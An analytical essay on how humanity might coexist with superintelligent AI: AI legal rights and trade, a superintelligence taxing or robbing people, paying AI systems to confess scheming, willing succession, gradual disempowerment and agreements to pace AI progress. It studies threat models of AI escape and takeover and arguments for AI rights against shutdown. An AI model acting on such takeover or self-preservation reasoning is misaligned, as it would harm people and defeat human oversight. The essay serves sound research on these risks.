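They also cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they have a long history of trading with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they come from people with similar abilities and needs, so they are weak evidence about whether trade would restrain an AI system that was about to outgrow its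 trading partners.

### When rights could make things worse

The proposed rights depend on one another. A contract is of little use to an AI system if someone can confiscate what it earns, so it also needs property rights. It needs the right to sue for harm because otherwise people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems full privacy or let them freely improve or copy themselves, since any of these could help them gain power quickly or unseen. They take no firm view on whether AI systems should vote, and point out that foreign companies manage without a vote.

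Rights would also make it easier to punish AI systems, because a system with money and customers could lose them, while one that owns nothing and expects deletion has nothing to lose. The law could forbid AI systems from buying weapons or political influence. It could base the penalties on how much a breach would help a system escape control, since the breach might cause no immediate damage.

Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that demanding rights for AI would be "a huge mistake", because people would then not be allowed to shut AI systems down. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, which reports the remark, replies that human rights law has always balanced the rights of one group against those of another. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would quickly override AI rights if a system tried to take over and failed. They are probably right, but Bengio's worry applies earlier,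 when a system has only begun to behave suspiciously. An owner who had to pay damages for destroying the system might wait for better evidence.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could do harm if an AI system that people could have defeated used its earnings to become unbeatable and then attacked. They still think rights reduce the risk overall, because in their model war is practically certain without rights.

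Much depends on that last assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems would win 50% of wars against humans if they had no property and 90% if rights had made them rich, and that rights would cut the chance of war to 20%. If war were certain without rights, granting them would reduce the chance of human defeat from 50% to 18%. If the chance of war without rights were only 30%, granting them would raise the chance of human defeat from 15% to 18%. Someone who thinks developers will probably keep control of their systems could therefore agree with everything Salib and Goldstein say about trade and still reject the proposal.

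### A superintelligence that needs human output

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) drops the assumption that people and AI systems have similar power. Thompson imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants zinc, which people produce, to make paperclips. If a government can still punish theft, and punishing it leaves people better off than tolerating it, the system buys the zinc. In Thompson's other three cases, the system is too strong to punish.

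| Case | Thompson's assumptions | If the system is patient | If it is impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival systems | People can move some of their production to a rival that takes less | It takes a modest share, and people stay | It takes everything, and people leave |
| One system with a lasting stake | People cannot leave, and the system will want their output for years | It taxes people, who have no say | It takes everything and goes on taking what little they produce |
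| A system with no lasting stake | It has one chance to take what people have, and they decide first how much to produce | It pays in advance, and people get a fair price | It ignores people, who live at subsistence level |

The first two cases involve the same calculation. Let S be what the system gets by taking everything in the first year. In each later year it gets only s, because people have left or have less reason to work. If it takes a modest share instead, it gets T every year. Suppose it values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's. It will then hold back if

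δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

For example, if S = 10, s = 2 and T = 6, the system holds back if δ is at least 0.5. With a δ of 0.9, it would get 60 in total by holding back and 28 by taking everything.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. Researchers have suggested building AI systems that care only about the short term, since they would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because such a system would have no reason to leave people anything for next year if it became powerful anyway. A short-sighted system may therefore be less likely to take control but worse to live under if it does.

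People could be useful to a patient autocrat without being free. Thompson concedes that the arrangement could amount to slavery, with the system providing food, healthcare and education only as far as they increased output. Taxation would prevent a mass-casualty event, but it falls well short of what most people hope for from living with superintelligence.

The last case is the most surprising, because people get a better deal from a system with no interest in their future. They refuse to produce more than they need to live on, so there is little worth stealing. If the system wants more, it has to pay in advance, which it will do if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. Thompson says that people fare worse in each successive case, but by his own payoffs they get a fair price here and only lose in the previous case, where they are taxed.

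This result depends largely on a change in what Thompson assumes. In the other two cases, the system gains more by robbing people who have little left than by trading honestly with them, but here he assumes the reverse. He can defend the change, since people who produce only for themselves have less to steal. People would also have to stop producing a surplus together, because a few million who continued would give the system something to take.

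All three cases assume that the system wants something only people will produce. Thompson says it cannot steal zinc that does not yet exist, but the ore is already in the ground, and a superintelligence with robots could take the mine. He only briefly considers a self-sufficient system, which would have little reason to rob people but might harm them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop. They would want to pay more if the damage were worse, but it is unclear what they could offer a system that needed nothing from them.

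### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, thinks a superintelligence might want human work because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage at a task when its opportunity cost is lower, even if the other party is better at every task. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billing, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it more slowly.

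Like the lawyer, an AI system could gain by paying someone else to do work it could do itself. Suppose that in an hour of computing time it can either do research worth $1,000 or make 100 repairs to its machines. Each repair it makes then costs it $10 of research. A person who makes one repair an hour and has no other work can sell that repair for anything up to $10. At $6, both gain, even though the system is a hundred times faster.

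Now suppose the system learns to make 10,000 repairs an hour, while its research is still worth $1,000 an hour. Each repair now takes time in which it could have done 10 cents' worth of research, so it will pay someone else at most 10 cents to do one. Both sides could still gain from trade at a wage of 5 cents an hour, but nobody could live on that wage. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage at something after the car arrived, but most could not earn enough from it to cover the cost of their feed.

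Salib and Goldstein say that more capable systems would generally gain more by hiring people, because the systems' own time would be worth more. In the example, that holds if the system improves faster at research than at repairs. If both improve a hundredfold, the top wage stays at $10, and if only the repairs improve, it collapses. The theory of comparative advantage doesn't determine which will happen. Human work might also keep its value because people stay better at some delicate physical tasks, or because AI systems trained on human writing come to prefer human service. Salib and Goldstein expect people to lose their lead at individual tasks eventually, and they call such a preference speculative.

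A living wage would not be enough either. Paying a person $6 a repair saves the system $4 an hour, or $40 over a ten-hour day. But that person also needs land for food and a home. If solar panels on the same land could power computing worth $100 a day, the system would gain $60 a day by taking the land and making its own repairs. Comparative advantage shows that trading with people is better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than robbing them. The market would not give the system a reason to forgo the extra $60. That reason would have to come from something else, such as a fine, the losses it would suffer in a fight, or some concern for people. It might not have to be a strong reason, because sparing people would take so little of a superintelligence's resources.

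Salib and Goldstein acknowledge the danger if energy is the scarce resource. People need energy to live, so a system that was short of it would seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that computer chips will be scarcer, since people can live without them. A system that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might then pay people to look after its servers, so that it could use all its chips for mathematics. If energy ran short, a powerful system might build fusion reactors. But it would probably use the cheap energy to run more chips, and it would eventually need more energy or land. Chips may be the scarce resource for decades, but a system that keeps growing will probably run short of something else too.

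### Whether law among AI systems would cover people

People who could no longer earn a living might still live on what they owned. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who is optimistic about trade with misaligned AI systems, compares such people to retirees, who live comfortably on savings, investments and pensions. The difference in power between people and AI systems does not trouble him, because any individual today is already helpless against the rest of humanity combined, yet few live in fear of it because the law protects them. AI systems that wanted a stable economy of their own might maintain similar laws.

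MIRI rejects this hope in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI systems may never need property law among themselves, since there might be only one dominant system, or several might merge or build a joint successor. Even if they had property law, it could exclude people. A farmer who takes a hen's eggs does not get a reputation as a thief, and his neighbours still trade with him. AI systems could likewise respect one another's property and take everything that belonged to people, without inconsistency.

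MIRI adds that AI systems might learn to trust one another by inspecting each other's minds, which people could not do. It compares human ownership under superintelligence to mice legally owning most of the property in a city. In its view, it would be strange if the city's human residents did not end up with the power, even though nobody could say exactly how they would.

Barnett's comparison with retired people is weakest on this point. Retired people can vote, they have children who can vote, and younger workers expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI systems do not become human. Critics replying to Barnett ask whether chimpanzees could have set up a law that kept people out of their forests. They also suggest that AI systems would invest better than people and come to own nearly everything.

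The second objection is less serious than it sounds, at least at first. Suppose people start with 90% of all wealth and earn 3% a year after spending, while AI systems earn 10%. After a century, people would be about 19 times richer but would own only about 1% of the total. They would live comfortably if the law still protected their share, but they would depend on courts and police in an economy that belonged almost entirely to AI systems. This outcome is close to gradual disempowerment, and it could happen even if property law worked perfectly throughout.

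History gives some support to MIRI. Salib and Goldstein mention that Edward I expelled the Jews from England when his loans came due, and that Portuguese inquisitors picked out rich merchants because they could extort money from them. They cite these cases to argue that AI systems need protection from people, but the cases are at least as much reason to worry that people will need protection from AI systems. In each case the law protected some owners and not others, and wealth made an unprotected group a more tempting target.

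Salib and Goldstein argue that people should keep enough power that AI systems would lose a lot by attacking, rather than rely on the systems' goodwill. An off-switch that worked only some of the time might be enough. A mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if people were about to lose could also work, since this would hurt AI systems much more than it would hurt people. They compare it to a retreating army burning its own crops. They accept that such measures would not deter a system that could win while losing almost nothing.

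Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the gap in power will be, and for how long. MIRI's analogy with hens and mice fits if people can do nothing that an AI system would notice, but it fits less well while people still run the power stations and own the factories that make the chips. An attack on human property would then also harm AI systems that had lent money to human companies or signed contracts with them, and those systems might object. The more business the two sides did together, the harder it would be to rob one without hurting the other. I think this is the best argument for starting early, but it would lose its force if AI systems came to trade mostly among themselves.

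### Paying AI systems to cooperate

Even without a change in the law, a company might offer an AI system computing time or money for admitting that its goals are not the intended ones, or for reporting other systems that are scheming. A system with little chance of taking over might accept. Suppose it has a 10% chance of escaping, and escape is worth 100 to it, so keeping quiet is worth 10. A reward worth 20 is then enough if the system thinks the company is more than 50% likely to pay.

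It may be hard to convince AI systems that people will keep their deals with them. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI system can already try to make deals with its owner, for example to share the profits of its work, but the owner is free to go back on them. Developers also routinely test models with invented situations, so a model has good reason to think that a generous offer is another test. If companies want AI systems to believe them later, they may need a way to mark genuine offers that they never use in tests.

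The company must also be able to trust the system. If the company rewards confession, a system with good goals might confess to bad ones. The company would need evidence it could check, such as a hidden flaw the system had put into its code. It would also have to decide whom to pay, since the system might be running as thousands of copies and its successor might have different goals.

A company could instead promise to store a retired model rather than delete it. This would cost little, and it might matter to a system that hoped someone would run it again. But on its own, the promise is a version of the right not to be deleted, and the system would benefit equally whether it cooperated or just kept quiet. A reward for cooperation would be more believable if the company gave it in advance to an independent trustee, who would release it once the system had kept its side of the bargain, though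 the system would still have to believe that the trustee existed.

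## Forms that coexistence could take

Contracts and property would settle only part of how people and superintelligent systems lived together. Somebody would also have to control the use of force and deal with rule-breakers, and the world would need a way to reach such an arrangement from where it is now. Company essays, philosophy and fiction describe six main kinds of arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who controls force | What people live on | What follows a breach | Violence on the way |
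|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI under human direction | Whoever directs the AI | Wages for a while, then shares or public payments | People retrain or shut down a disobedient AI, but may have no remedy against its directors | None in the plan, though a rival might attack to stop it |
| A guardian | The guardian | What the guardian provides | People have no remedy | The guardian has to disarm states somehow |
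| A mixed society | Public bodies that include both | Property, wages and a basic income | Courts and police act | None, if both sides accept the law early enough |
| Separation or a reserve | Each side at home, but ultimately the stronger one | Their own economy | The weaker side can do little | Possibly a fight over the border |
| Willing succession | The machines | A pension from the machines | People have no remedy | None for those who agree |
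| No superintelligence | Human governments | Much the same as today | Other governments penalise the cheat | Possibly, to enforce the ban |

### AI that takes orders

Most AI companies hope for superintelligence that does what people ask. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) suggests that powerful AI could fit a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. Such AI could cure most diseases, lengthen lives and speed up growth in poor countries, though spreading the gains fairly would take deliberate effort. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes a similar future in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He proposes solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country has too much of it.

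Both essays devote much more space to what AI would do for people than to who would control the weapons. Amodei favours a coalition of democracies that uses AI to gain military superiority and offers to share the benefits with countries that cooperate. A government outside the coalition might be tempted to start a preventive war unless it trusted the coalition to keep sharing the benefits after the coalition no longer had to.

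Amodei expects people to keep working for a time and thinks a large basic income may be part of what comes afterwards. Altman proposed something similar in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), estimating that an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and private land could pay each American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. People would then receive a share of what the machines produce without having to work. However, the plan covers only Americans, and most people live in countries with no large AI company to tax.

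In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that his earlier essay had set out the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. He now thought it deeply unclear whether today's political and social systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

Even perfectly obedient AI would have to obey someone. *Wisdom at the Brink*, a 2018 draft by the historian Michael Bess, argues that whoever monopolised obedient AGI could suppress every rival project and perhaps disable nuclear missiles by hacking them. The outcome would then depend on the character of a few people. Bess finds some hope in past restraint by powerful states. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to build an empire, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell publicly argued for a preventive war. In the late 1980s, the Soviet leaders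 around Mikhail Gorbachev gave up their hold on Eastern Europe.

These cases show that leaders sometimes choose not to dominate others, but neither is a close match. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Gorbachev's circle believed that their empire was heading for economic and technological decline. A group whose machines made everyone richer each year would have no such reason to give up power. The group's successors would also have to be as restrained as its founders.

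### Rule by a guardian

Bess imagines a benevolent group of this kind in a story set in 2114. A retired Boeing engineer praises the Freedom Party, which controls the world's network of obedient robots and has a global monopoly on military force. Education and health care are free, everyone gets a comfortable basic income, and a shield in space has reversed global warming. Critics can hold rallies, but there are no real elections, and the same president has been in charge for about thirty years. Some critics suspect that the machines now make the decisions, though the engineer's daily life would be much the same if they did.

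Bess thinks a hundred-year-old Chinese woman who remembered the turmoil of the mid-twentieth century might find this system acceptable, while a Swedish or British woman of the same age would call it soft totalitarianism. They would disagree even if they knew exactly how the system worked, so better evidence about AI would not settle their disagreement.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark describes a "protector god", an AI that intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their lives and hides so well that many doubt it exists. It has to allow some preventable suffering, since a world without accidents would reveal it. People could keep their elections and armies, but the armies would work only as long as the AI let them, and nobody would notice a change in its aims until it acted.

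Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. A mother and her baby are the only case he knows in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. But the baby's control is narrow. Crying gets it fed, yet it has no say in where the family lives, and it will eventually grow up. Developers would have to instil a concern for people that lasts as the system improves, which is a large part of the alignment problem. If they succeeded, people would be unusually safe, because the system would look after them even when they had nothing to offer it.

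Bess doesn't explain how the nuclear powers in his story lost their weapons, though the Freedom Party's critics complain that nobody had a choice. A guardian that could disable every missile at once might take over without killing anyone, but if it could disable only nine in ten, a government might respond by firing the rest. A government might also fire its missiles if it merely suspected a guardian of trying to disable them.

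### One law for people and digital minds

In another of Bess's stories, set in 2119, the robots belong to all humankind, with the United Nations as trustee. The narrator, Bruce, works for a UN agency that catches people who try to build superintelligence outside the rules, and the culprits go to prison for life. The robots usually find them first, by spotting suspicious hardware purchases and payments. People and robots live side by side, but the robots are property rather than citizens. Yet Bruce admits that the robots devise the laws, economic policies and military decisions. The Security Council debates their suggestions and usually finds them sensible.

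Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what would happen if some machines had at least the same moral status as people. They assume that suitably built AI could be conscious, which is controversial. They identify a difficulty that could arise even without hostility, because most rules about equal treatment assume that populations grow slowly, but software can reproduce as fast as someone can pay for the hardware.

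Suppose a country of the future includes the whole world, with a constant eight billion people and one million digital citizens. If the digital population doubles every year, after 13 years it reaches

1,000,000 × 2<sup>13</sup> = 8.19 billion,

and digital citizens outnumber people. The table below also supposes that everyone has one vote and an equal share of a fund that pays out $80 trillion a year.

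| Year | Digital citizens | Human share of the vote | Annual payment to each citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 99.99% | $10,000 |
| 10 | 1.02 billion | 89% | $8,900 |
| 13 | 8.19 billion | 49% | $4,900 |
| 20 | 1.05 trillion | 0.8% | $76 |

Digital citizens would have only 11% of the vote three years before they became the majority, so people might not see the problem until it was nearly too late to outvote them. The new minds would presumably work and the fund would grow, but it would have to become about 130 times larger in 20 years to keep paying each citizen $10,000. Otherwise, an equal payment would fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which is probably far less than a person needs.

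Paying each citizen according to how much they would benefit could be even worse for people. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The energy would support 120 times as much life if it went to the digital minds, which is a strong argument for giving it to them.

Elections would be vulnerable too. Bostrom and Shulman conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Otherwise, a billionaire with enough computers could create enough voters to form a majority, even if none of the digital minds wanted power for themselves.

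Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share a single vote with the copies. A mind with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy. The law might also require creators to post a bond large enough to support their offspring, or to get a permit under a quota. They check whether such rules are unfair to machines by asking whether people would accept them for themselves. If anyone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, governments would very likely limit births. This argument is persuasive about rapid copying, but shared votes look less fair once the copies have lived apart for twenty years and no longer agree.

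*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that the paper it responds to conflates two possibilities. A single digital mind might have stronger claims than a person, or a great many ordinary digital minds might collectively outweigh people. Limits on copying would help with the second possibility, but not with one enormous mind that could make better use of a continent's electricity than the people living there.

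*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* finds the later list too conservative and too anthropomorphic. It compares the list to trying to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where the Declaration's basic concepts no longer work. Voting, for example, assumes that someone can count the voters. If a mind can split into a thousand minds for an afternoon and then merge again, it is unclear how many votes it should get.

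A fair constitution would also have to last through a great deal of digital history. If a digital society ran a thousand times faster than a human one and had one war, revolution or mass seizure of property per century of its own time, humans would live through an upheaval about every five weeks. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human safety would require an "ultra-stable peace".

They also think attackers might gain more than they do now. An army that massacres a population destroys the economy it wants to capture, but a hacker could replace a population of digital minds and leave the hardware running. In Fearon's bargaining model, such a war would also leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

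### Living apart

People and machines might avoid the problem of sharing institutions by living in different places. The biophysicist Gregory Stock argues in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, that AI has no reason to compete for the Earth. People live in a thin, wet layer at its surface, while machines do better in cold, dry places and could have all of space.

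This may be true of a mature machine civilisation, but today's AI depends on power stations, chip factories and people to maintain them, so people and AI would need the same things before either could leave Earth. Computers are also hard to cool in space, where they need large radiators because a vacuum doesn't carry heat away. And distance alone wouldn't protect people from an AI system that blocked sunlight to collect the Sun's energy.

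Stock describes something closer to dependence than separation. He points out that people already build AI's data centres, mine its materials and connect it to their weapons, and he asks why it would want to get rid of such good servants. This may give AI a reason to keep people alive for now, but robots could eventually do the same work.

A powerful AI might set aside part of the Earth for people, who could farm, trade and govern themselves there. A coastline would make a good border because both sides could see when someone crossed it. However, the AI would decide whether to respect that border. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty in 1868, but took the land in 1877 after prospectors found gold there. People in a reserve would likewise be safest on land the AI had no use for.

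### Handing over willingly

Some writers would be content for machines to replace people. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), treats future machines as humanity's descendants. People would live for a while on taxes from robot companies and, when they had nothing more to contribute, give way to the machines.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity rather than resist it. He later said he thinks this succession is inevitable because humanity has no common government or point of view, and because researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level. Over time, he argued, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

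Even if Sutton is right about who will end up with power, whether people should welcome it depends largely on what the successors value, and an early handover might go to worse successors than a later one. His point about disunity is also a reason to doubt that a handover would be peaceful. If people can't agree to limit AI, they are unlikely to agree to let it replace them, and those who refused would face a takeover.

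A simple utilitarian argument would go further than Sutton does. If digital minds get far more well-being from each unit of resources, people should give them everything and let humanity die out once it is no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom describe this argument but prefer a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and people get 0.01%. In utilitarian terms, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. It might also be more than 90% as good for people as keeping everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth. If they multiplied the world's resources a million times, 0.01% of the total would be a hundred times what people have today.

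Making sure that people keep their 0.01% share is harder. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to preserve the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. Whether anyone should engineer consent this way is debatable. They reply that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences anyway, so they may as well choose ones that let everyone live well.

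### A world without superintelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, would rather not build a successor. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues against combining high intelligence, broad generality and high autonomy in one system. Tools with only one or two of these properties could still help design drugs or drive lorries. MIRI also thinks an aggressive enough policy response could prevent catastrophe.

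Bess would delay building superintelligent machines until someone could show that they were stable and obedient, but he doubts that governments will show so much restraint. Governments would also have to enforce the delay, and stopping a secret project in a nuclear-armed country could itself start a war. If Amodei is right about what AI could do for medicine, many people would also die during a long delay whom AI could have saved.

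This arrangement appeals mainly because people would not have to rely on promises from anything stronger than themselves. But a ban on superintelligence alone would still permit AI that could do nearly every job. That might be enough for people to lose control of their future without a war.

### Why peace may not be enough

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if no AI system sought power and each did what its owner asked. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have always needed human labour and thought.

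In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms serve people because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the same work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that uses AI. For human workers, employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules that do not apply to software. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives firms another reason to use AI.

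Workers might get little warning before their wages fall. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

Governments have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is partly why states came to provide schools and political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens less. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less reason to listen to everyone else. AI could give any government a similar income, along with police that never refuse an order.

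A government's incentives can reverse even if its values don't change. Suppose a government collects 900 in taxes from human workers and 100 from AI companies. A new policy would take land from towns for data centres, reducing tax revenue from workers by 10% and raising revenue from AI companies by 10%. The government would lose 90 and gain 10, so it would have a financial reason to refuse. If automation later changed its revenue to 100 from workers and 900 from AI companies, it would gain 90 and lose 10 from the same policy.

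Culture has depended on people too, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the damage it can do. Ideas that AI systems wrote, spread and selected among themselves would not have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney and newspapers wrote about it, so it entered the training data for later models. People could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of instructions. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

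Losses in one area could make losses in the others harder to reverse. As AI companies earned more of the national income, they could spend more on lobbying against limits and persuading the public to accept automation. Voters might respond by taxing the companies and sharing out the money. That would help people pay for food and housing, but they would depend on the government for their income, and the government would no longer rely on their taxes. If people then asked for protection from manipulative AI media, the government would also gain more control over what they could read. A country that refused to replace people with AI might fall behind its rivals in wealth and weapons.

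In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might be richer than they are now, but most economic activity would serve purposes they neither chose nor understood. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools for making and sharing art than ever but little influence over the states they live in. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford to live.

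Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. They quote a 2024 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AGI and go extinct as a result. He put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is far more pessimistic than that of the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

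The step from losing influence to dying is the weakest part of the argument. As with a takeover, even slight concern for people might keep them alive, unless competition was too intense.

### Whether people could live on capital and law

Matthew Barnett's comparison with retired people suggests that people without jobs could live on what they owned. Kulveit and colleagues accept that investments or public payments might keep people well off even as wages disappeared. But they cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. During the industrial revolution, England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs despite starting from a strong position.

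The example of the aristocracy is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would lose their livelihoods. Many aristocratic families stayed rich long after they stopped running the country. But those families owned estates, while most people today own very little and would depend on continued government payments.

Governments already support many people who can't work. Shulman and Bostrom compare a protected human population to the elderly, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family, all of which society pays to look after. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because today's taxpayers can expect to grow old and need a pension themselves, whereas AI systems never will and would need some other reason to support humans.

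Good institutions might protect people whose work the state no longer needs, if those institutions were built early enough. Norway has earned a huge amount of money from oil and remained a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were older than its oil industry. This is a good reason to establish legal protections before AI earns most of the money. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its schools and police stations, so we can't infer from it how a state would behave if it needed nobody.

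AI might even make those protections stronger. A police robot trained to refuse unlawful orders could be more dependable than a frightened conscript. Amodei also thinks AI could strengthen democratic institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that could argue for their interests and keep up with faster systems. These safeguards would all depend on who could retrain the machines, since an update could remove a robot's ability to refuse.

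People might also notice what was happening and stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost influence. If millions of people lost their jobs while they could still vote, they might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that general prosperity could hide the loss of power, and that those who benefited would use their money to resist limits. The outcome may depend on whether the harm becomes obvious while people can still act, so a late and sudden fall in wages would be very dangerous.

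Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they expect limits on AI's influence mostly to delay it. They propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. These measures would show how much control people had handed over to AI, but not whether they could take it back. A government could test that by running a ministry or a railway without AI for one week each year, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

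## Agreements to limit how fast AI power grows

Most safeguards against a war with AI, or against slowly losing control to it, would take years to build. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, partly to give researchers more time to test whether systems are aligned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for significant deception. He compares studying the risks in those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in more instructive ways, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This assumes that lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

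A slower pace should also make war less likely. A side that expects to be much weaker next year has a reason to fight now, and gradual change leaves more time for concessions. This is as true between the United States and China as it is between people and AI systems. But if one country slows down and its rival does not, the slowdown could cause the kind of sudden power shift that its supporters want to avoid.

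A capability cap (a ceiling on how capable AI may become) would prevent a shift in power for as long as everyone obeyed it, while a speed limit only postpones the shift. There is no agreed measure of capability, so the most detailed treaty proposal limits the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to count. The three main designs also differ in most other ways.

| | Pacing | A treaty to halt | Threatened sabotage |
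|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How quickly companies build on their newest models | Large training runs and some research | Any attempt to dominate others through AI |
| Who checks | Outsiders working inside the companies, and perhaps regulators | Inspectors and spies | Spies |
| What happens to violators | Bad publicity, or an order to stop if the law allows one | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Cyberattacks, then possibly missiles |
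| How it could cause war | A rival that keeps going might gain a sudden lead | Members might attack a country that refuses to join or seems to be cheating | The victim might retaliate |

### Slowing down without stopping

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown yet. The statement calls for an international effort, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). OpenAI similarly said, in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that AI development may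 at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it.

Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps. First, each leading company would embed outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, who would check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Banks sometimes have supervisors among their staff for the same reason. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination may be legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter for the later steps because a rival has little reason to believe a company's promise to slow down unless someone independent can check it.

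In November Amodei also proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that safety work would be exempt, and that authorities could also stop the training or use of highly capable models that fell short of safety standards. Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals.

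The length of the wait would matter most if AI started to improve itself very quickly. Two weeks makes little difference while a new generation takes six months to build. But if AI could design and train its successor in a day, a 14-day wait would still allow about 24 generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. The limit would therefore slow progress much more during an intelligence explosion than it would now, which is presumably why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor. However, a company might evade the limit by updating one model continuously and never declaring a new one.

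AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing for safety research. The government would adjust the minimum as AI grew more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that share, so a company that used it to make its models more powerful would also be helping its competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to decide what counts as safety research.

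An older paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop work when a model fails. In one version, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. A company then has less reason to hide a bad result, since its competitors would not overtake it while it fixed the problem. But it would also have to pause when other companies' models failed, so the most careful developers might be the least willing to join.

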